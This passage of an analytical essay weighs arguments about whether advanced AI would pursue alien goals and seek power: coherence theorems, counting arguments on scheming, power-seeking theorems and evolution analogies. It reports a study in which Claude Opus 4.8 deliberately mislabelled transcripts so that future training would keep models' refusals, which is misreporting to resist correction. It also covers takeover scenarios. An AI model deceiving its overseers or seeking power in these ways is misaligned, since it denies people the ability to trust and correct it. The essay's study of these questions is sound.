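- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between them.

The tea drinker violates transitivity. But the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that this theorem doesn't mention exploitation or loss. To get from "a capable AI won't throw away things it values" to "a capable AI will maximise expected utility", you need a money-pump argument for each axiom, and those arguments rest on assumptions that could be false.

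Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical piles of cash would make you prefer that pile. But the extra dollar probably wouldn't decide it. If it wouldn't, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

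A gap in your preferences looks exploitable. Suppose you have the egg and a dollar. You might swap them for the album, since you don't prefer the egg and dollar to the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, since you don't prefer the album to the egg. You would have lost a dollar, but your preferences didn't require you to accept both swaps. Thornley proposes a policy that prevents the loss: never choose an option if you have already turned down something you strictly prefer to it. After giving up the egg and the dollar, you would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. If your strict preferences are transitive and you can foresee the trades, you can follow this policy without acting against any preference. So it seems an agent can be immune to money pumps without maximising any utility function.

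A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* found this very weak, saying that the theorems exist whatever we call them and that completeness is reasonable to expect. The commenter challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent, powerful and economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and isn't very dumb. The complaint about the title is mostly a dispute over words, but the challenge is fair. One answer might be an AI that learned its preferences from people, whose own preferences are incomplete, or one that would need too much computation to compare every pair of options.

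Adam Bales, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, agrees in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that the argument fails, but he rejects a different step. He wants only to predict how AIs would behave, so he treats a preference as a disposition to choose. On that approach, he suspects that the money pump for completeness works, but there is none for continuity. Suppose an agent will never risk outcome C for any chance of something better than it has. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to avoid any smaller risk. That may be odd, but each penny buys the agent a lower risk of C, so it never suffers a guaranteed loss. Bales doubts that advanced AIs would necessarily avoid behaving like this.

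The crystal-making AI violates continuity if its rule forbids even the smallest risk of leaving people with less than their billionth, no matter how many crystals it could gain. The missing money pump is therefore the one that would have ruled out absolute protections for people. Such a rule would be hard to follow, because almost everything an AI could do carries some tiny risk to somebody, and a workable version would have to tolerate risks below some level.

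Even if Thornley and Bales are both wrong and every capable AI satisfies all four axioms, that wouldn't doom people, because the axioms don't determine which utility function an AI has. The AI with a cap on crystals can satisfy all four and still leave people a tenth of the universe. Nobody could pump it for money, and it would have no reason to see its cap as a mistake. Bales makes a related point when he asks whether knowing that AIs behave like maximisers would help us predict what they'll do. He concludes that the sort of goals they develop, if any, may sometimes matter more.

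A common answer to Grace and Thornley is that an AI clever enough to rewrite itself would keep removing its own inconsistencies until none were left, however messy it was at the start. Grace replies that the pressure to become coherent has finite strength, and nobody knows how fast it would work on a given system. It might not even make the system more coherent. She imagines an entity that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and decides to value them the same as pears, but its preferences are still circular.

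She thinks such mistakes are probably rarer than real improvements, and I expect a superintelligence would eventually notice the circle. The bigger problem with the appeal to self-improvement is that an AI with Thornley's policy isn't losing anything, so it has nothing to repair. And an AI with a cap will want to keep it because, as Bostrom argued, most agents would want to keep their present terminal goals. Self-improvement may make a muddled AI consistent, but that is no reason to expect it to make a modest goal limitless.

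### How consistently current models pursue anything

The argument so far is about machines nobody has built. Studying current models can't settle it, but it can show whether training tends to produce consistent pursuit of a goal, and two studies from 2026 suggest different answers.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or in a different way each time. An archer whose arrows all land a foot to the left of the target has a consistent fault, and one whose arrows land all over the place doesn't. Statisticians call these kinds of error bias and variance, and the total divides neatly:

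error = bias² + variance.

The researchers defined incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average. Because incoherence is a share, a model can become more incoherent even as its total error falls. If its error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while its variance falls from 0.10 to 0.06, its incoherence rises from 0.25 to 0.60.

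The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning partly reflects harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same science question or software repair. Longer attempts were again more incoherent, although they succeeded about as often as shorter ones.

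The effect of size was less clear. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models from scratch to imitate each step of an optimiser searching for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

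Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs may cause something like industrial accidents and be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They add that optimisers of a fixed goal are a tiny fraction of possible systems of the relevant kind, so we shouldn't expect an AI to become one without considerable effort. That argument proves little by itself, because systems that can write a grammatical paragraph are presumably a tiny fraction too, and developers routinely train those.

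The experiments are also limited because they measured bias as distance from a right answer, which the researchers thought matched what training rewards. A model that gives inconsistent answers to a chemistry question might still act consistently towards some outcome it favours. The researchers worry that if developers trained capable models on badly specified objectives, the resulting bias would make up most of the error. A system can also reduce its variance. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is often impractical for actions in the world, which an AI can't undo, but an AI can average its plans before it acts.

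The other study, a recent Anthropic experiment, changed a sceptic's mind at least a little. Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must want anything. They compare AI to a robotaxi that learns to find its way around any city, and say that such general skill brings something like wanting with it. The reviewer answers that the car would drive round a closed road because its design produces that output from that input, just as a chess program's design makes it defend its queen. But on reposting the review, the reviewer added a note about the experiment, in which models graded transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time when negative grades would lead to "punishment", and 3% of the time when positive grades would lead to it.

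In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a set of 18 transcripts in which another Claude model refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance or with experiments designed to distress AIs. Opus 4.8 had to say whether the other model had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no. In one version of the prompt, developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models *not* to behave that way, so an honest label would discourage such refusals. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When the prompt said instead that developers would train against transcripts labelled "compliant", it gave the wrong label in 3.3% of attempts.

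The transcripts and the correct answer were the same both times, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. Four other Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of attempts when honesty would discourage refusals. Models from other developers did so in 1% to 14%. Lynch and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because they chose transcripts about things Claude models tend to treat as morally important. They also searched for failures, so the figures don't measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

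The reviewer called the result "not yet a goal, but it's a gesture toward one", which seems about right. Opus 4.8 did choose its actions for their consequences, and it favoured an outcome nobody had asked for. But that outcome was for future models to keep refusing to do harm, which is hardly an alien purpose.

Opus 4.8 also didn't behave much like a maximiser. In a further test, the researchers stated that a model counts as non-compliant even if it refuses for ethical reasons. An honest label would still have discouraged future refusals, so an AI that cared only about preserving those refusals would have had as much reason to lie as before. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label in 92.2% of attempts.

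## How many possible goals include flourishing humans

An AI that wanted to change as little on Earth as possible might leave people to flourish, and so might one that had a use for only nine tenths of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares can admit that such goals exist as long as they are rare. The usual case for their rarity is a counting argument:

1. There are very many possible goals.
2. Few of them have flourishing people in their best outcomes.
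3. Developers can't aim precisely enough to give an AI one of those few.
4. So an AI's goal will almost surely not be one of them.

An early version of the argument appears in MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), a summary of the views of Yudkowsky's institute. MIRI argued that a superintelligence with a random utility function would do nothing of value with the galaxy, because it would be unlikely to want a civilisation of people leading interesting lives. SE Gyges, who quotes the passage in *Counting Arguments and AI*, thinks this is the same mistake creationists make when they calculate the chance of a protein assembling itself in one go and ignore the small steps by which natural selection produces it. In modern AI, the nearest thing to a random draw is an untrained neural network, which produces only noise.

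This worry is fair to the 2013 passage, but the third premise is meant to address it. How much that premise establishes depends on what "few" means. One possible goal is to have flourishing people and exactly one paperclip, another is to have flourishing people and exactly two, and so on without end. So infinitely many goals include flourishing people, and infinitely many don't. To call the first group a small share of the whole, you need a probability measure, a rule that assigns sets of goals a number between 0 and 1, with 1 for the set of all goals.

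The argument needs two measures. Let G be the set of goals whose best outcomes include flourishing people. Let μ(G) be its share of all possible goals, and P(G) the probability that a particular way of building an AI produces a goal in G. The second premise is that μ(G) is tiny, and the conclusion is that P(G) is tiny too. But P(G) can be large even if μ(G) is tiny. Only one of the ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers reaches your friend, but you can dial it easily because you know it. Similarly, the small size of G makes it hard to build an AI with a goal in G only if the builders lack information about which goals those are, or can't use the information they have.

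A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, accepts this and still defends counting. The commenter suggests, using admittedly made-up numbers, that a random neural network that happened to be superintelligent might have one chance in 10^9999 of being friendly. Training on human text might raise that to 20%, and further training to 50%. Counting provides a starting point, but the final estimate depends almost entirely on what you think training does.

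### Twenty features

Suppose that a flourishing future needs 20 separate features, such as freedom, health, friendship and something interesting to do, and that an AI's goal has to get all of them right. If each has an even chance and they are independent, the probability of all 20 is

(½)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million. If each has a 99% chance instead, the probability is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The list of features is just as long, and human values are just as complicated, but the future has gone from almost certainly bad to probably good.

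The chance of getting every feature right depends as much on whether the features are independent as on the odds for each one. Suppose there is an even chance that training gives the AI a good grasp of what people care about and makes it care about the same things. If it does, the AI gets each feature right 99% of the time, and if not, 50% of the time, so each feature has a 74.5% chance overall. If twenty such features were independent, they would all come out right only 0.3% of the time. Because they largely succeed or fail together here, the true figure is 41%.

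If each of the 20 features has a 50% chance, the chance of getting all of them can be anywhere from 0 to 50%, depending on how they are related. They might conflict, as safety and freedom sometimes do. If each has a 99% chance, the chance of missing at least one is at most 20 × 1%, or 20%, so the chance of getting all of them is at least 80% however they are related.

It also matters whether a future needs every feature. If each of twenty features independently has even odds of being right, 211 of the 1,048,576 combinations get at least 18 right, or about one in 5,000. Whether 18 would be enough depends on how badly goals close to human ones might turn out. Someone who multiplies twenty probabilities together has to defend the probabilities, the assumption of independence and the number of features, and only the number of features has much to do with how complicated human values are.

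### The principle of indifference

The usual justification for starting with even odds is the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when you have no reason to favour any of them. It works well for dice, but it gives different answers when you describe the same possibilities differently.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge. The puzzle is how likely a random chord, a straight line across the circle, is to be longer than a side of the triangle. The answer is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two ends at random on the edge. It is 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method treats all its possibilities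 as equally likely, so the word "random" isn't enough to determine which one to use.

The same thing happens with goals. The AI from the previous section maximises ln(1 − *h*) + ε ln *h*, where *h* is the share of the universe it leaves to people. Suppose you know only that the weight ε lies between a trillionth and 1, so that *h* lies between about a trillionth and a half. If every share in that range is equally likely, people have an 80% chance of getting at least a tenth of the universe. If every order of magnitude of ε is equally likely, so that a weight is as likely to be between a trillionth and ten trillionths as between a tenth and 1, the chance is 8%. The AI is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from which quantity you assumed was evenly spread.

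One reply is that the choice hardly matters, because friendly goals are rare under almost any description. The commenter with the made-up numbers says that making them common would require putting a lot of very specific information about people into the measure. The post's author answers that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, and gives DNA as a comparison. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, presumably only a tiny fraction would give it legs, and most would grow blobs of brain. Yet most animals that clever have legs, because evolution selects for them.

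The commenter seems right that a measure containing no information about people won't favour them. But developers train AIs on a huge amount of writing by and about people, so such a measure doesn't describe their training well. The comparison with legs is also incomplete, because legs are useful to animals in many environments, whereas nobody has shown that training selects as reliably for goals that leave room for us.

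### What counting gets wrong about neural networks

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope tested this kind of reasoning on a question with a known answer. They were criticizing Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on AIs that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith estimated a 25% chance of such scheming if developers use standard methods to train AIs that have goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme. One of his reasons was that very many goals would motivate an AI to scheme, while an AI that got high reward without scheming would need a fairly specific goal.

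Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to ordinary learning. Researchers had trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 example sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible totals, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign a total to every pair. An astronomical number of these get all 992 examples right, but almost all of those give nonsense for every other sum. If training picked one of them at random, the network would only memorise the examples, whereas real networks usually learn to add.

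Training avoids bad solutions even though networks can represent them. In another experiment, researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Many of them were close neighbours of the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of new examples right.

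So μ(G) can be tiny while P(G) is close to 1. Belrose and Pope go further and conclude that counting provides no evidence at all, and that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Even if they are right about scheming, an AI could pursue alien goals openly, so their figure isn't an estimate of the chance that people would flourish.

Carlsmith replied in the comments that people often reason sensibly in roughly the way Belrose and Pope forbid. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, and you know nothing else, you shouldn't be very confident that it is Mortimer P. Snodgrass. If a city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others, you should take seriously the idea that Bob ate at a Chinese one, even though he didn't choose by lottery. Carlsmith relies on a "hazy" counting argument of this sort, which gives scheming substantial weight because there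 are many ways to end up with a schemer. The addition example doesn't refute this argument, because people who know how networks behave aren't as ignorant as someone who knows nothing about Bob. But the argument doesn't support "almost surely", because other evidence can outweigh the count. If Bob grew up in Naples and talks about pizza all day, the number of Chinese restaurants is very weak evidence about where he ate.

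Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs rather than behaviours. If a network were a memory of 100 bits, a general rule for addition might take up 20 bits and leave 80 free, so 2⁸⁰ settings of the memory would contain the rule. A table of memorised answers might take up 60 bits and leave 40 free, so only 2⁴⁰ settings would contain the table. Those settings would produce many different behaviours on new sums, but the settings containing the rule would still outnumber them by about a trillion to one. Counting programs, you would therefore expect networks to generalise, as they do.

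Hubinger thinks the same count favours scheming. Suppose it takes 50 bits to specify the goal an AI's makers intended, but only 30 to specify that the AI has some long-term goal. The remaining bits can take any value, because an AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to act aligned in training. Schemers would then outnumber aligned AIs by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. One of the essay's two authors answered that this isn't indifference, since it builds in a strong preference for short programs, and that real networks don't much resemble the idealised computers for which the mathematics works. Hubinger conceded that actual training isn't purely a preference for simplicity, but considered it a reasonable first approximation. The bigger difficulty is that the result depends entirely on which number of bits is larger, and nobody has measured either one. If the 30 and 50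 were swapped, aligned AIs would outnumber schemers by the same factor.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right things to count. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested applying the principle of indifference only to whatever explains everything else. If an AI had a "goal slot", whose contents you could change without affecting its abilities, its goal would explain its behaviour, and you might reasonably assign equal probability to each goal that could fill the slot. But Belrose and Pope expect training to produce a collection of habits that people later describe as a goal, because a system that could pursue any goal would have to store a great deal that was useless for its training task. If they are right, counting possible goals is a poor way to predict what training will produce.

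In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares make a narrower argument than MIRI did in 2013. They consider an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks, bright colours or, more likely, a mixture of such things, because all of them lead to a red barn. They choose only among goals that fit the training, which is far more sensible than choosing among all goals. But Belrose and Pope's network also had endless ways to fit its training. And a commenter on the essay pointed out that in the video game where an AI learned to run to the end of the level rather than fetch the coin, moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem.

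Another commenter answered that a game-playing AI is a poor test because it isn't clever enough to scheme. An AI that understood it was in training could want almost anything and still fetch the coin every time, so more examples wouldn't reveal or correct its goal. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that gradient descent may keep replacing the parts of such an AI with better ones, without preserving whatever goal the old parts had worked together to achieve. If so, whether the AI's goal was friendly would make no difference to training. Some goals could still be more likely than others, depending on how the parts arise. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* points out that the vast majority of possible goals are neither what developers intended nor an obvious by-product of training, but that it is hard to explain plausibly how an AI would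 acquire most of these.

### What "most" means in the power-seeking theorems

Another way of counting is to work out what would be useful for most goals an AI might have, rather than which goals it would have. This turns Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis into a claim that mathematicians can prove.

Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), studied agents that move between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the best policy collects the most reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. Suppose an AI can either let someone shut it down or go into a workshop, where it will choose one of three projects and work on it forever. The four endings have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order. There are 24 possible orders, and shutdown gets the top reward in 6 of them. If the AI cares only about where it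 ends up, the workshop is the better choice in the other 18.

That is roughly what "most" means in the theorem. For any list of rewards, at least half the ways of shuffling them among the states favour the option that keeps more possibilities open. You don't have to say how likely any particular reward is, which is an advantage over the arguments above. But shuffling treats the states as interchangeable, so the result depends on how you describe them. If the AI can also choose which of three lights stays on when it shuts down, shutdown has three possible endings, the same number as the alternative, and is best in half the shuffles.

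The theorem isn't true just by definition, since Turner and colleagues give an example where one move gives an agent more power than another, by their measure, but is no more likely to be optimal. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), later extended the result beyond perfect maximisers to any decision-maker that can be directed at different outcomes by changing its settings. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that trained AIs will tend to seek power for most reward functions, in so far as they optimise the reward they were trained on, which many AIs may well not do.

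The workshop example includes no people, and the theorem doesn't imply that they would die. If people can switch the AI off, it has a reason to stop them, but it could do that by hiding the switch. Killing everyone would also close off options, since it is hard to undo. This is little comfort, because an AI with a fixed goal keeps its options open only until it takes the one that best serves that goal, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that option includes people.

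### Random goals and near-absolute power

Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) is more sceptical. As Christian Tarsney explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think seeking power is one of them. You can make power useful by definition, for instance by defining it as the ability to achieve your ends without sacrificing anything, but you then learn nothing about whether an AI would make the sacrifices and take the risks involved in seizing control from humanity.

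Random goals don't by themselves make an AI hostile to humans. If it must choose between one outcome with people and one without, and we know nothing that favours either, it is as likely to prefer the one with people as the other. An argument that humans would not survive therefore has to rest on there being many more possible outcomes without people than with them, or on people interfering with the AI's goals.

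Tarsney tries to identify what is true in the idea that agents with different goals would tend to seek power. He calls a utility function randomly generated if it comes from a distribution in which swapping outcomes doesn't change the probabilities, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and the agent almost surely cares about something. On his definition, an agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can bring about every lottery it could in the other and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with a randomly generated utility function is more likely than not to choose the situation that gives it more power. If the extra power expands its options in every direction, as more money or computing power might roughly do, the agent will choose that situation with probability 1 and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

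Most real choices are less simple, because they make some outcomes easier to reach and others harder. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two buttons. The first button lets you rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets you raise one outcome's chance to 3/12 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the other nine should prefer the first button, because its chance of a good outcome is 1 with the first and 11/12 with the second. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent among the rest should prefer the second, because its chance of getting what it wants is 1/9 with the first and 1/4 with the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will do in such cases, so you have to know something about what they want.

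The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximiser prefers anything to absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks his results are more informative about an AI with a good chance of taking over than about one with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life. This is the most worrying part of his analysis, because Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about the first kind of AI.

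Even so, gaining power need not mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, and who are all so meek that they would accept anyone's suggestion. Each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents that want different things and won't defer to each other can't all have such power, and an AI with alien goals would probably be in that position with us. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that an agent won't necessarily seek power just because power would make one of its goals easier to achieve. Agents have several goals, and one of them might make the agent unwilling to disempower humanity for the sake of the rest. A maximiser's utility function already weighs all its goals together, so for a maximiser this objection is about what that function contains.

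Suppose an AI gets absolute power and has a randomly generated utility function. Leaving ties aside, Tarsney's first condition implies that each of *n* outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. If people flourish in *k* of them, the chance that it chooses a flourishing future is *k*/*n*, which is the simplest form of the counting argument. If an outcome is a complete arrangement of the atoms in the solar system, *k*/*n* is extremely small, because nearly all arrangements are clouds of gas and dust. If an outcome is more like a chapter heading in a history book, *k*/*n* could be quite large, because many more headings would describe civilisations than clouds.

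Counting arrangements of atoms leads to an implausible conclusion, even though it may look like the more scientific choice. Nearly all arrangements contain neither flourishing humans nor paperclips, so an AI with a randomly chosen goal would almost certainly want some particular cloud of dust. Nobody would know how to train an AI to want that, and nobody expects one to. Tarsney himself does not claim that the goals of real AIs will be close to random.

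## Whether an AI trained on human data would have alien goals

Real AIs get their goals from training rather than from a random draw, so whether those goals would be alien depends on what training does. Yudkowsky and Soares predict in chapter 4 of their book that a mature AI's preferences will be complicated, practically impossible to foresee and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Many sceptics reject this, partly because today's models mostly behave decently.

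### What evolution did with us

The chapter's main illustration is a story about two aliens who try to guess what evolution will make humans want. Natural selection favours genes that get copied, so one alien guesses that humans will care only about spreading their genes, eating only nourishing food and having sex only to produce children. The other guesses that they will want things that have gone along with spreading genes, such as tasty food and sex. *IABIED Book Review* explains that the second alien is right. People now understand genetic fitness, but they still use contraception and sweeten their coffee with sucralose, which has no calories.

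Selection could only act on what our ancestors did. In a world without sucralose, a taste for sweetness and a desire for calories led to much the same meals, so selection couldn't favour one over the other. The AI that ran to the end of the level instead of fetching the coin went wrong in the same way. The review adds that an optimiser may favour simple goals, and hunger is much simpler to build into an animal than a concern for genetic fitness.

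Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to develop similarly unintended preferences. Gradient descent strengthens whatever inside a chatbot produces pleasing replies. In one version of their story about Mink, a chatbot trained to delight its users, its favourite conversation turns out to be a string of nonsense words. No user typed anything like that during training, so training had no chance to remove the preference. They compare it to the human taste for sucralose, which did not exist when our taste for sweetness evolved.

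Some critics think the sucralose example supports the opposite conclusion. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* notes that people in rich countries eat so much sugar that it harms their health and fertility, so sucralose brings us closer to evolution's goal. Eating sweetener doesn't distract people from having children. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues more broadly that humans are a success by evolution's standard, and there are indeed more than eight billion of us.

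These are fair points about results so far, but the book's claim is about motives. People who use sucralose to stay slim usually aren't trying to have more grandchildren. Contraception is a better example, and birth rates in many countries are now too low to keep the population steady. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares says he hopes nobody disputes that people regularly trade genetic fitness for other things. He also makes a more controversial claim, that if an AI valued goodness only in the way we value genetic fitness, the future wouldn't be particularly good.

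Still, genetic fitness was unusually hard to make an animal want. It depends on what happens after the animal dies, and none of our distant ancestors had the concept, so evolution could not attach a desire to it. A modern language model does have a concept of kindness, which training could attach a desire to.

### Developers can check their work

The philosopher Will MacAskill, in a short review of the book, accepts that evolution is a fine way to show a layperson that training for something doesn't guarantee getting it in new situations. But he thinks it is a bad guide to how hard alignment is, because no one was trying to make creatures that would pursue genetic fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas developers will be trying to make AIs that pursue the intended goals in unfamiliar situations. Developers can watch an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones chosen to trip it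 up, shape it in finer detail than evolution shaped us, and partly inspect its workings. They can also train it not to want power, a desire that evolution rewarded.

*IABIED Book Review* describes a related argument from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu that training an AI might be more like a child picking up values while growing up than like evolution. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network. The reviewer isn't fully convinced, because one common method of training chatbots resembles evolution in having two stages. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. The reward model plays the part of our inherited tastes, and the chatbot's training plays the part of a lifetime's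 learning.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* suggests comparing training to selective breeding instead. Breeders choose the trait they want and check each generation, and they have produced some very gentle dogs. However, they started with an animal whose nature they already knew fairly well, and they have never had to predict how a dog would behave if it had power over people.

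Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had misread the chapter. On Gillen's reading, the comparison with evolution supports only the first step of the argument, that the preferences a training run produces depend on the training in complicated ways that we don't understand well. This is enough to conclude that fools shouldn't attempt alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should attempt it with present knowledge because some complications are also hard to spot and some are hard to fix. Some would appear only after an AI had thought for a long time, corrected itself or built new AIs. They concede in the book that if every complication were visible early and easy to solve, their message would be that everyone dies if any *fool* builds it.

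MacAskill's tools are for spotting and fixing complications, so Gillen thinks the list doesn't address the analogy or the complications that appear late. Gillen's version of the argument is better than the one MacAskill attacked, but it makes the argument's gaps easier to see. Gillen notes that the chapter doesn't support the claim that complications are hard to fix. Another reader objected that few people would take the book to be discussing a single training run, and that it doesn't carefully explain what happens when developers examine the results and adjust. Gillen didn't remember such an explanation either. He thought readers could work it out if they accepted that odd goals are hard to detect from behaviour and that repairs often fail in new situations, both of which MacAskill doubts.

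In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI gives a version of the argument that does not rely on evolution. He argues that training for success tends to produce a mind with many competing drives, which happen to balance when it does well in training. He says today's models show many signs of such drives, and developers tend to hide the problems rather than remove their causes. For example, developers may painstakingly teach a model to behave well, but the good behaviour collapses when users switch to Portuguese.

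Bensinger agrees that engineers have tools evolution lacked, but he doubts those tools would be enough in a race to build superintelligence. MacAskill answers that if today's work is merely insufficient, someone needs to explain how we can be so confident it will stay insufficient, even with more time and help from AIs.

Bensinger's best answer is an analogy to a ruler who thinks he is safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The general still becomes able to seize power at some point, and tests from before that point may not reveal what he'll do after it. This is a good reason to distrust the tests, but it isn't evidence that the general is disloyal, because a loyal general would pass them too. To judge his loyalty, we'd want to know something about his upbringing.

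### The actress and the drunks

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that developers first train an AI model on a vast amount of human writing, so it has to learn early on what people mean by "honesty" or "harmlessness". Belrose and Pope go further in their essay *AI is easy to control*, which *IABIED Book Review* also discusses. They argue that human values can't be very complicated, because they appear throughout books and conversations and nearly everyone in a society understands them. A model should therefore understand them well before it can copy itself or invent new technology.

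Some people also hope that human values are a "natural abstraction", a concept that many different learners arrive at because it summarises a lot of detail. For example, anything that studies forests will probably form a concept like "tree", because it saves describing every trunk and leaf separately.

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, another page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model can learn to predict people without becoming like them. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a model to an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar as an individual. She doesn't become drunk by doing this. If she did, she would start mixing up drunk Alice and drunk Carol, and her predictions would get worse.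 Similarly, a model that predicts people's accounts of taking drugs shouldn't end up thinking as if it were on drugs.

People sometimes predict how an angry friend will act by letting themselves feel a little of the anger. Yudkowsky and Soares say this works because we have the same kind of brain as our friends. They argue that a language model starts out with nothing in common with us, so it can't use itself as a template for predicting people. They imagine a company training an AI only on the kindest things people have ever written. They admit its words might make them cry, but they say its kindness would still be a performance.

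Yudkowsky and Soares are right that predicting someone is different from being like them, but the comparison with an actress assumes a large part of what they need to show, which is that the AI has wishes apart from its character's. The actress had a life before she walked into the bar, and she wants to be paid and to go home afterwards. An untrained network has no wishes of its own that could persist while it plays a character. It might acquire some while learning to predict, or later, when developers train it to solve maths problems and please raters. But it might also have no wishes except those of the character it learns to play.

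They end by saying that anyone who thinks the actress will come to resemble her role needs additional arguments. That's reasonable, but a lack of such arguments doesn't make a resemblance "vanishingly unlikely".

### Knowing what people value

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that the release of GPT-4 should have made people at MIRI more optimistic. MIRI had long stressed how complicated human values are. Barnett took this to mean that they expected it to be hard to build something that could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. He called this the value identification problem. He thought GPT-4 came close to solving it, since it usually gives sensible moral advice about situations you describe.

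The usual reply is that nobody at MIRI doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values, and that the difficulty was always making it care about them. Barnett accepts that caring is a separate problem and doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares. He argues that MIRI expected both parts to be hard, and that one of them turned out to be easier.

One commenter compared a model's knowledge of human values to 4,000 unlabelled nodes in a network of a trillion. Their existence doesn't help much if nobody can find them and connect them to the AI's motivation. Barnett answered that you don't need to find them, because you can ask the model in English and use its answers.

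That may work for ordinary questions, but the commenter doubted that GPT-4 would give the right answer about what kind of utopia to build. Barnett replied that no human knows that either. He said an AI with ordinary common-sense morality wouldn't immediately do anything drastic and irreversible, but would work out with people what to do next.

A harder problem arises if a more powerful AI searches for whatever outcome the language model rates most highly. Suppose the model wrongly gives top marks to one terrible outcome in a million, while one outcome in a billion really deserves them. If the AI searches ten billion outcomes, it will find about 10,000 mistakes and 10 real successes:

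10 / (10 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%.

If an AI picks one of these outcomes at random, it has about one chance in a thousand of picking a good one, even though the model's ratings are almost always right and the model would pass almost any ethics exam people could set. But if an AI considers only a few sensible plans and uses the model to rate each one, it will hardly ever run into a mistake.

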